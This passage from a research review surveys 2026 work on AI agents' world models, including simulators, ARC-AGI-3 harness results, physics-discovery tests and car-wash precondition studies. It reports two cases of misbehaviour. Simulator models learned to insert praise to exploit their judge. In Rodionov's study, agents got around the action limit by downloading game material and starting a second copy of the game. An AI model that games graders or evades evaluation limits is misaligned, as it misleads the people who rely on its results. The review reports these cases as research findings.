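| Everyday apps, easiest level (AppWorld) | 21% | 82% |
| Everyday apps, hardest level (AppWorld) | 2% | 38% |
| Office work across three applications (OfficeBench) | 2% | 26% |

With sixteen simulated attempts to choose from, the retail score with lookups rose to 77 per cent.

The order of the lookups matters because each one can show what to look up next. A customer record may lead to an account, then to a policy, and then to an exception that decides the outcome. If there are ten possibilities at each of the three stages, a model that reads one item at a time needs at most four reads. A method that has to choose all its reading in advance may need to cover about 900 of the 1,000 possible paths to be 90 per cent reliable.

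The same model predicted far better once it had the facts about the system's current state. Much of a general model's apparent weakness at predicting what actions will do therefore comes from not knowing that state. The low scores for office work across three applications show that looking up the state isn't always enough. Lookups show only how the system is now, so the model still has to keep track of changes it has imagined but not made.

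### Qwen-AgentWorld: one simulator for seven domains

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two models trained to simulate web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, tool calls, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The training data include more than 10 million records of agents acting in such environments.

Training had three stages:

1. The models learned to predict each response of an environment from the history and the latest action, and also studied texts on fields such as law and medicine. Responses that merely echoed the action counted for only 5 per cent of their normal weight.
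2. They learned to reason before predicting, from 7,094 worked examples. For each, the team generated three candidates and kept the best if it was good enough.
3. They made predictions and received rewards. Nine tenths of the reward came from a language model that compared each prediction with the real response, and one tenth from programs that checked for definite errors.

The models learned to exploit the judge by inserting praise into their predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". A simulator that did this would be dangerous for judging options, because it would predict success whatever the action did. The team used the checking programs and stricter instructions for the judge to reduce the problem.

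The Qwen team then tested the models on 2,170 predictions from seven domains. GPT-5.2 graded the predictions from 0 to 100, combining scores for accuracy, consistency and three other qualities. Simulator training raised the larger model's score from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller model's from 47.7 to 56.4. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.8. The larger model's lead over GPT-5.4 is tiny, and the Qwen team designed the benchmark. Every model did worst on web search, where the best score was 37.8, because search results depend on facts that the simulator would have to know.

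To test transfer, the team gave a model the third stage of training on terminal sessions only. Its score rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on tool calls. The team concludes that the model had learned general facts about how environments respond. But the gains on the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very fast for learning new facts. The model may mostly have learned to use knowledge it already had, or to write in a form that the judge scored higher.

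Better evidence comes from agents that were trained in the simulator and then tested in real environments. The team simulated 4,000 tasks for OpenClaw, an assistant platform that the simulator had not been trained on. Training on these tasks raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one real benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When a general Qwen model was the simulator, training raised the score by 1.3 points on the first benchmark and did not improve it on the second.

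Another experiment trained an agent inside the simulator. As with the lookups, the result depended on how much information the simulator had about the starting state. After ordinary simulated training, the agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 applications, fell from 32.4 to 31.5. When the simulator also received instructions about the hidden state of each system and the faults to introduce, the score rose to 36.1.

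### Rewarding an agent for predicting well

The second training method improves the agent itself instead of building a separate simulator. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), researchers from Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College let a small agent act, record each result, and then train it to predict those results. The agent reasons first and receives a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the real result:

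$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 1-\cos\left(E(\hat s),E(s)\right)<\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat s$ is the predicted state and $s$ the real one. *E* turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, the cosine measures how similar two such lists are, and τ is the tolerance. No one has to supply expert examples or say whether the agent completed its task.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench (customer service) |
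|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Copying the real next states word for word | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Rewards for predicting well | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Rewards for completing tasks | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Rewards for predicting, then for completing tasks | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The figures are shares of tasks completed, so they are direct evidence that training in prediction can improve choices. A control supports this, because rewarding only the correct format gave scores hardly better than no training, at 15.1 per cent in ALFWorld and 32.2 per cent in customer service. On ALFWorld tasks outside the training distribution, prediction training alone also raised success from 6.8 to 29.2 per cent. With both prediction and task rewards, success reached 90.1 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for task rewards alone.

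Word-for-word training harmed this agent, but in *From Word to World* the same type of training produced a simulator that was 99.9 per cent accurate in ALFWorld. The two experiments used different data, but together they suggest that a model can predict an environment very accurately and still act very badly in it. The agent recovered to 80.4 per cent after later training on task rewards.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a similar benefit from training an agent to predict. The agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent. The share of forecasts in its reasoning that proved right rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent.

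One of the tasks was to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting messages. Before the training, the agent predicted that a new routing rule would be enough, and it kept changing routing settings until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would check whether the recipient existed before it looked at any routing rule. The agent added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and the messages went through.

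### Simulating several actions before choosing one

An agent can use predictions more deliberately by comparing the predicted results of several actions before taking one. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a procedure, used during training, in which a model proposes several actions, a world model predicts what the agent would see after each, and a further estimate gives the chance of completing the task from there. An agent can then choose the action with the highest estimate. LeCun's proposed design plans in much the same way but adds constraints.

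This procedure uses only one predicted outcome for each action, unlike the formula for p(a). Even with the true probabilities, the most likely result of deleting the second copy in the storage example is a lower bill with all data intact. A simulator that returns only the most likely result would be right 70 per cent of the time but would never predict data loss, which has a 26 per cent chance of happening. To find that risk, the agent has to sample many outcomes or ask specifically what could go wrong.

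An agent can have access to perfect predictions and still fail to benefit from them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that can process images a copy of the environment where they could try an action before taking it. The tasks covered games, navigation and robotics. Most of the models did worse on average with access to this simulator, and some hardly ever used it. Their main problems were deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. The GPT-5 models were the exception, so newer systems may be getting better at this.

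Another problem with prediction training is that a model scored on a whole web page has to learn all the text, most of which has no bearing on the next decision. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) instead had agents state what they understood and what they were unsure of, and built the training targets from these statements. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained to predict the next observation.

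### When a forecast should change a decision

Suppose an agent has a familiar option, and a world model predicts that a new one would be better. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, a preprint from September 2026, propose switching only if

$$S-B-\xi>0$$

*S* is the predicted advantage of the new option. *B* bounds how far errors in the world model could distort *S*, and ξ bounds the error from estimating *S* with a limited number of simulated runs. If *S* exceeds ξ but not the sum of *B* and ξ, the agent should test the new option first. If *S* doesn't exceed ξ, the agent should keep the familiar option. This is essentially the earlier condition for a reliable ranking, extended to whole courses of action.

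A model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it can rank options correctly. *Dual-Frontier* proves that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse the ranking of two options when they are nearly equal. A model can also be wrong about every transition and still value every option correctly, if its errors concern things that don't affect the goal. For example, a simulator that gets every timestamp wrong may still be good enough for deciding which files to delete.

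Long plans need a wide margin. Suppose each step can earn at most 1 point, ten steps remain, and the transition model puts 5 per cent of the probability on the wrong outcomes at each step. The paper's worst-case bound on the error for one action is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10\times 9\times 0.05=2.25$$

Comparing two actions doubles this to 4.5, so the agent could switch only if it predicted an advantage of more than 4.5 points out of a possible 10. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

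Actual errors are usually smaller than the worst case, so the agent can also estimate *B* from experience. In the simplest version, it takes past comparisons whose true advantage is known and ranks its forecasting errors from smallest to largest. With 99 comparisons and a tolerance of 10 per cent, it uses the 90th smallest error as *B*. The error on a new comparison of the same type will then exceed *B* at most 10 per cent of the time.

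That guarantee assumes that the new comparison resembles the old ones, which is least certain when the option is new. It also limits harmful or useless changes as a share of all requests, not of accepted changes. If an agent accepts changes on only a fifth of requests, a limit of 10 per cent would allow half of those changes to be harmful or useless.

The experiments show how much harm an agent can do by always trusting its world model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues used Qwen-AgentWorld to propose revisions to the tool calls of small agents and compared rules for accepting them. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

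| Rule | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the world model | 69.1% | 65.0% | 56.3% |
| Always accept the revision | 22.5% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| *Dual-Frontier* rule | 78.1% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

Qwen-AgentWorld had the best overall score on its developer's own prediction test. But on BFCL v4, a benchmark of function calls, accepting every revision made an agent that had been doing fairly well perform very badly.

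The highest scores in the table need independent confirmation. On API-Bank, the agent's own call failed on 35 per cent of requests and the revision failed on 33 per cent. If these failures were independent, both would fail on about 12 per cent of requests, and no rule for choosing between them could succeed on more than about 88 per cent. A score of 98.6 per cent is possible only if the two almost never fail on the same request, which would be unusual because a request that is difficult for one tends to be difficult for the other.

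The rule reduced harmful changes from 5.1 to 0.3 per cent of requests in small artificial worlds. This result is easier to trust because the researchers could calculate the true effect of every decision, but those worlds had only 16 states and four actions.

*Dual-Frontier* also proves that watching an agent fail, however many times, may not reveal whether its world model or its decision-making was at fault, because the missing evidence can lie entirely in actions the agent never tried. Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents that perform badly. To get that evidence, someone has to try those actions, preferably on a duplicate if they can't be undone.

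The number of trials needed to tell two options apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between their success rates. Telling a success rate of 0.90 from 0.89 takes roughly 100 times as many trials as telling 0.90 from 0.80. When a new option is predicted to be only slightly better and could do serious damage, keeping the familiar one is usually more practical than running enough trials to compare them.

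## Can agents work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment?

In the prediction tests above, models had records of how an environment behaves, or could rely on general knowledge of things like shops, kitchens and computers. Options are harder to judge when an agent doesn't know the rules and can learn them only by acting. ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games without instructions, tests whether agents can learn rules this way. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

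### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player can press a key or click on a cell, and some games also let it undo its last move. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels, and a level ends when the player meets an unexplained condition. The first level is easy, and later ones add new rules or combine old ones.

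The designers tried to make background knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. To test that two games were different enough, they checked whether one program could solve both in less than half the length of two separate programs. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure luck alone couldn't win any level after the first.

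*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a game called ft09, which has answer squares and goal squares. The markings on each goal square show what colour the surrounding answer squares should be. Clicking an answer square changes it to the next colour in a fixed order, and the player completes the level when every answer square has the right colour. At the start, the player knows none of these rules. It sees coloured patches and can click on any of 4,096 cells.

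In later levels of ft09, a click can also change nearby squares. Suppose three answer squares stand in a row, the only colours are red and blue, and a click changes both the clicked square and the squares next to it. The first square is red, the other two are blue, and all three should be blue. A player who still believes that a click changes only one square will click the red one, which turns it blue but turns the second square red. The right solution is to click only the two blue squares. The goal is the same as before, but the player needs a new transition model to see which clicks achieve it.

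An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so an agent scores better by thinking a move through than by trying things at random.

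The results for single games in Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, fit a simple formula. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third counts three times as much, and so on. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent needs a larger number *a*, it gets this share of the credit:

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

In a game with six levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29 per cent, while one that finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. This standard is strict for people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

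### Why did Astra score both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent?

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the March release, 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for Astra in September. These are ARC Prize's own results on games it has not published.

Astra's 62.7 per cent came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. On the same day, ARC Prize also tested Astra with its Provider Adapter. This harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between turns and to condense the conversation when it gets too long.

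| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra was not given the rules in either harness, and the neural network was the same in both, so the difference must come mostly from what the agent could remember. Even without reasoning, Astra did better with the adapter than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

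OpenAI had described the problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

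OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but independent evidence supports it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) examined Astra's published runs on the public games. With the Standard harness, Astra finished 12 of the 25 games and later lost or abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly recognized. With the adapter, it finished all 25 and lost 4 of 132 rules. The count of 4 may be too low, because the adapter hides most of the reasoning in which a lost rule would show up.

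The 99.9 per cent score shows that the network can work out the rules of these games, and the 62.7 per cent score shows that it often fails to write down what it will need later. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it treats every company's model alike and that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. OpenAI replies that its customers use the other settings. The relevant score for a company choosing an agent is the one for the harness it will use, but the lower score still matters if the agent will ever have to hand a job to a fresh copy of itself that has only the previous copy's notes.

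The choice of harness also affects claims about progress. Press reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain for less than two months.

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI models learned to finish the games. The comparison favours Astra somewhat, because the human testers had no scratch pad, whereas Astra kept compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order.

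### Agents that write the rules as a program

An agent that can run code can write its world model as a program, which makes the model easier to test. Rodionov built a system that does this with OpenAI's models:

1. The agent writes Python functions that record the state of the game, predict the effect of each action and check whether the level is won.
2. A separate program replays all past actions through these functions and checks that they reproduce what the agent saw.
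3. The agent simplifies its code, replacing special cases with general rules.
4. It searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that wins.
5. It plays that sequence in the real game and stops as soon as the screen differs from the prediction.

The third step is there because many programs fit a handful of observations, and Rodionov expects the simpler ones to be more useful on later levels. In effect, the instruction gives the agent an inductive bias toward simpler programs.

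On the 25 public games, the system scored 58.12 per cent with GPT-5.5 and finished 15. With GPT-5.4 it scored 41.29 per cent and finished eight. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent with the official harness. That test used different games, but the gap is far too large for the difference in games to explain much of it. GPT-5.5 did fairly well when it could keep and test a program, but could barely play with the official harness, where it had to work everything out again each turn.

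Rodionov discarded some earlier results because the agents had used resources outside the game. One appears to have downloaded material about its game, and another appears to have started a second copy of its game to try out moves. Testing moves on a copy would be good practice in the storage example, but here it got around the limit on actions. The final version hid the games' names, blocked internet access and prevented agents from starting a second copy.

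The results varied a lot between runs. On ft09, the system scored 100 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 57.80 per cent with the stronger GPT-5.5. On another game, GPT-5.4 solved seven of nine levels and GPT-5.5 only four. Rodionov suggests that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong model of the game and keeps refining it instead of looking for alternatives, but he didn't test this explanation.

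It is plausible, though, because checking a program against past observations can't catch an error about something the agent has never tried. On the first levels of ft09, each click changes one square. A program that assumes every click works this way will pass every check until the agent clicks a square that also changes its neighbours.

### Looking for what the program leaves out

OPINE-World addresses this weakness in two ways. First, the agent keeps notes in ordinary language alongside its program, where it can record suspicions too vague to turn into code. Second, the system counts how often each outcome has followed each action on each type of object, and uses these counts to suggest what to test next.

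The counts are useful because the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. If clicking one type of square sometimes changes one square and sometimes several, the agent must be treating two different situations as one. Suppose it has seen the first result six times and the second four times. The system estimates the probability of each result *e* as

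$$\hat q(e)=\frac{1+C(e)}{m+n}$$

where *C(e)* is the number of times that *e* happened, *m* the number of possible results and *n* the total number of observations. Here the estimates are 7/12 and 5/12. The system then measures how mixed the results are with normalized entropy:

$$\eta=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_e \hat q(e)\log\hat q(e)$$

An η of 1 means all results look equally likely, and an η near 0 means one is almost certain. Here η is 0.98. If the agent notices that all four squares in the second group had a small mark, splitting the cases by that mark lowers η to 0.54 for unmarked squares and 0.65 for marked ones. Both values stay well above 0 because each group has so few observations, which gives the agent a reason to test both kinds of square again.

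With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4 per cent on the public games and finished 20 of the 25. The model alone scored 1.5 per cent. Rodionov's system scored 63.7 per cent in a comparison by Courtis and colleagues on the same versions of the games. Without the counts, OPINE-World's score fell to 58.2 per cent and it finished 12 games.

The failures without the counts are better evidence for early commitment than Rodionov's suggestion is. In two games, the agent repeated similar sequences of moves without testing objects it needed to understand. In a third, it tested too little at the start and kept planning with a wrong rule. Adding random actions didn't solve the problem and often disrupted plans that would have worked. The agents needed a way to identify what they hadn't tried.

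These systems have been tested only on the public games, whose style their designers could study. Astra's adapter result on unpublished games is therefore better evidence that an agent can handle a new game. The program-writing systems, however, let people read the rules an agent has inferred and check them before it acts.

### How people and models correct wrong conclusions

Liu, Warrier and colleagues also asked people to think aloud while playing. They collected 144 runs from 64 people on the 25 public games and compared them with published records of AI agents, including OPINE-World. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, they marked every point at which a player accepted a false conclusion about the rules.

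The AI agents accepted 593 false conclusions in 119 runs, an average of about five per run, and later corrected 451 of them. People accepted 15, or about one for every ten runs, and later corrected 11.

The counts can't be compared directly, because the agents wrote down far more. An agent that has to produce working code must make exact claims, such as that an enemy returns to its starting point after eight moves. A person can just say that the enemy "follows me". The researchers found vague but useful descriptions like this in 50 per cent of the human runs and 14.3 per cent of the AI runs. A vague belief is less likely to count as false, and a person may hold a false belief without mentioning it. People said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule, without offering an explanation, while the agents did so 29 times.

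The rates at which players corrected false rules are closer, at 73 per cent for people and 76 per cent for the agents. Both rates are probably too high for players in general, because the 144 human runs and 119 AI runs all ended in success, which excludes any player who accepted a false rule, never corrected it and gave up. The rate for people is also based on only 15 cases, so it could be anywhere from about half to nine tenths.

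The way players explored may be better evidence of early commitment. When people acted to gain information, they had no particular hypothesis 40.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.7 per cent for the AI agents, although another 35.5 per cent of the agents' information-seeking combined several purposes. Both groups tested specific hypotheses about half the time. A player who only tests existing ideas may never touch the object that would show those ideas are incomplete. People triggered 98.4 per cent of the main rules in the levels they reached, while each AI system triggered between 87.4 and 95.3 per cent.

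The AI agents could sometimes reach the goal without knowing all the rules. With the adapter, Astra finished every public game after triggering 287 of the 320 main rules.

### Experiments in worlds with altered physics

The games have exact rules and show most of the relevant information on screen. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 22 simulated worlds with noisy measurements and, in some cases, hidden objects. Each world has its own laws of motion. In one, the force between particles keeps switching between attraction and repulsion. In another, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones.

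The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round it chooses where to place particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and the simulator returns their positions with a small random error. At the end, the agent submits a short explanation of the law and a program that predicts motion. To pass, the program must predict new cases with a normalized error below 10 per cent, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model grades the explanation against a rubric written by experts.

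Claude Opus 4.7 passed 45 per cent of its runs on the 11 public worlds when scored on prediction alone, and GPT-5.5 passed 64 per cent. Across all 22 worlds, when the explanation also had to be right, Opus passed 26.4 per cent of single attempts and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7 per cent. With five attempts at each world, Opus solved half of the worlds and GPT-5.5 solved about a third.

The change in ranking shows why prediction alone is a poor test of whether an agent has worked out the rules. In a world where gravity weakens unusually slowly with distance, an open-weight Qwen model submitted an ordinary inverse-square law. Its predictions were almost perfect on the test cases, but its explanation scored only 0.5 because the law was wrong. Like the networks that predicted planets' orbits without finding Newton's force law, the model could go wrong at distances the test didn't cover.

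The researchers also looked for the main cause of each failure to predict on the public worlds:

| What the agent failed to do | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Calculate motion correctly when particles come very close | 2 | 8 |
| Choose experiments that could tell rival laws apart | 8 | 1 |
| Write code that matched its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
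| Tell a real effect from measurement noise | 4 | 0 |
| Act on warning signs when fitting the law to the data | 2 | 2 |
| Know when to continue experimenting | 3 | 0 |
| **Total failures** | **30** | **20** |

The exact numbers are uncertain because Opus 4.7 classified the runs and had to pick one cause for each. But many failures had little to do with understanding the world. In the world with an inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct law and failed only because their programs mishandled a particle passing straight through the centre. Errors like these would make an agent's forecasts wrong even when its explanation was right.

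In other failures, the agent clearly committed to a wrong idea too early. Two runs of Opus in the world with the switching force differed only in their random seed. In one, Opus measured particles over long periods, saw their speeds rise and fall, and found the switching. In the other, it decided early that the force was constant over time, then measured over shorter and shorter periods. A switching force looks constant over such short periods, so these measurements could not have shown that the idea was wrong.

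An agent could make the same mistake in the storage example. If it compares the two copies of the customer files at noon and again ten minutes later, they may match both times. It has to wait until the next day to find out that one service writes new records at night.

Agents also explained away evidence they had already collected. In the world with invisible particles, Opus once measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could cause, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. No failed run of either model in that world proposed hidden particles. Wiemann and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds, while its prediction error continued to fall. They think the model settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. Opus's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds.

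### What small games leave out

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions. It finished games it had not seen before, mostly with fewer actions than the median person, which is very hard to do without some model of what each action does. Marcus's complaint about the lack of a lasting, updatable record fits the Standard harness better, where Astra often lost track of what it had learned. A harness that preserved Astra's reasoning largely fixed this problem in these games.

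But ARC-AGI-3 is easier than most real situations in several ways. Its games are deterministic, so a single trial can show what an action does in a given state, and a single wrong prediction proves that the model needs changing. In a real system, a restart might corrupt a database once in a hundred times, so one clean restart is little evidence that restarting is safe. Courtis and colleagues say that their system would need major changes to handle randomness.

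Mistakes also do little harm in the games. A player who loses can restart the level and only gets a lower score. The designers made sure that people could solve every game, usually within minutes, and the first level teaches the basic idea. The game also shows when a level is complete, so a player who has guessed the wrong goal finds out. A company's storage system gives no such signal when an agent misunderstands what counts as losing customer data. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is a general intelligence.

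In other ways the games are harder than ordinary work. An agent in a company usually gets its goal in words, and it can read the manual, inspect the logs or ask somebody. Its training also covers a lot about file systems, but nothing about the rules of ft09. An agent that can learn a game from nothing might do better on work its training covers, provided it notices when a system works differently from what it learned.

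It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the games are to a new model. A developer can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this probably happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The scored games in ARC-AGI-3 are unpublished, which rules out simple memorization, but practice on similar games could still help. If Astra had a lot of such practice, its score is weaker evidence that it can work out the rules of environments that don't resemble puzzle games.

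The lower scores in *DiscoverPhysics* suggest that noise and hidden causes make the task much harder, but they don't prove it, because the two benchmarks tested different models. GPT-5.5 did badly on ARC-AGI-3 too, and the physics study was done before Astra's release. Running Astra on the altered worlds would better test whether its ability extends beyond exact, visible rules.

Practicing on a copy of a company's system would make mistakes low-stakes again, but the copy has to include everything that affects how the real system behaves. For example, if the copy has no customers, it receives no new records at night, and the agent could experiment for weeks without learning that the real system differs.

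## Can models tell whether an unusual option would serve the goal?

A player in a game can check an idea by trying it, so a more direct test of judgement is to ask a model whether a given option would achieve a stated goal. The best-known question of this kind, which spread on social media in February 2026, is whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away (50 in some versions). Walking is quick and free, but it leaves the car at home, so its chance of success, p(a) in the earlier formula, is zero at any distance.

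### Walk or drive?

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model ten times that February whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Only five chose driving every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose it seven times, and 33 models never did. The usual reasoning in the wrong answers was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

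Wunderlich's company, Opper, also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5 per cent chose driving. The rest probably answered too fast, and nobody would conclude that they don't know a car has to be at the car wash. Yet in its report on LeCun, 鉅亨網 treats the same mistake by language models as a sign that they can't represent physical cause and effect at all.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) provides evidence against that reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 trials of the 100-metre question with a bare prompt. It passed 17 of 20 when told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. When it was instead given details about the user, including where the car was parked, it passed only 6 of 20. Sonnet evidently had the necessary fact and used it once it had to state the task.

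However, the remedy can fail in a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all 100 trials with those instructions alone. When they were part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products, it passed none of 20 trials in one version and six of 20 in another. This is a problem for agents because a harness usually adds its own long instructions.

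There is little evidence on newer models. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive, for the right reason, but the poll asked it only once, and a single answer can easily be luck. Perplexity's Sonar got the question right on Wunderlich's first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes. In ten more runs it made much the same argument but concluded each time that one should walk. Newer models may also have seen the question in training, since it became famous.

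### Changing the errand

A model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash might say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that changing the errand separates these two explanations. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk, so a model that still says "drive" was not basing its answer on whether the car was needed.

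They began with seven open-weight models and a score for how strongly each preferred walking at distance *d*:

$$s(d)=\ln\frac{P(\text{walk}\mid d)}{P(\text{drive}\mid d)}$$

The score is positive when the model prefers to walk. The team varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, the score should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative throughout, because no distance makes walking work. But the car-wash score fell with distance in nearly the same way as the coffee score, and was only lower by a roughly constant amount:

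$$s_{\text{wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)-c$$

The average gap *c* was between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. For six of the seven models, it was too small to change the choice at short range, and they switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only 0.9, so a gap of 2.5 was enough. All seven models treated the need for the car as one consideration to weigh against the distance, when it should have decided the choice. The models had to answer immediately and might have done better with time to reason.

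For a broader test, the team built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday choices. In each pair, a small edit removes an unstated precondition and makes the other option better. For example, changing a couch to a lamp removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. Human raters confirmed the right answer to every version. If $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the option that respects the precondition when it applies, and $p_R$ how often it chooses that option when the precondition is gone, its selectivity is

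$$S=p_A-p_R$$

A model that always answers "drive" has a perfect $p_A$ and a selectivity of zero. The table shows these July 2026 results alongside Wunderlich's from February.

| Model | Car-wash question | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | not tested | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
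| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 of 10 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 of 10 | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | not tested | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 71.5% | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never solved the car-wash question but respected 94 per cent of the preconditions in CORE-100, so the car wash is an unusually hard case. Across the ten models, $p_A$ was 73 per cent for pairs where something had to be brought along and at least 92 per cent for every other type. GPT-5.4's $p_A$ for the bring-along pairs was 47 per cent. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" less than half the time on average. Several models in use in mid-2026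 therefore still made the car-wash mistake when the errand was different.

Yet every model erred more often in the opposite direction, by treating a precondition as if it still applied when it no longer did. An agent with this habit would reject good new options, but it would seem careful on a test made up only of bad ones. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the team kept only pairs on which raters largely agreed.

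Results from the same design cast doubt on prompts that seem to fix the problem. The team tested three such prompts on four models, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for a list of necessary conditions. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model reliably raised selectivity, and only by 0.04. Jo's remedy may work better, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the need for the car in all 100 successful answers. But neither study of that remedy included an errand for which walking was the right choice.

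### Finding a new use for a tool, and checking that it works

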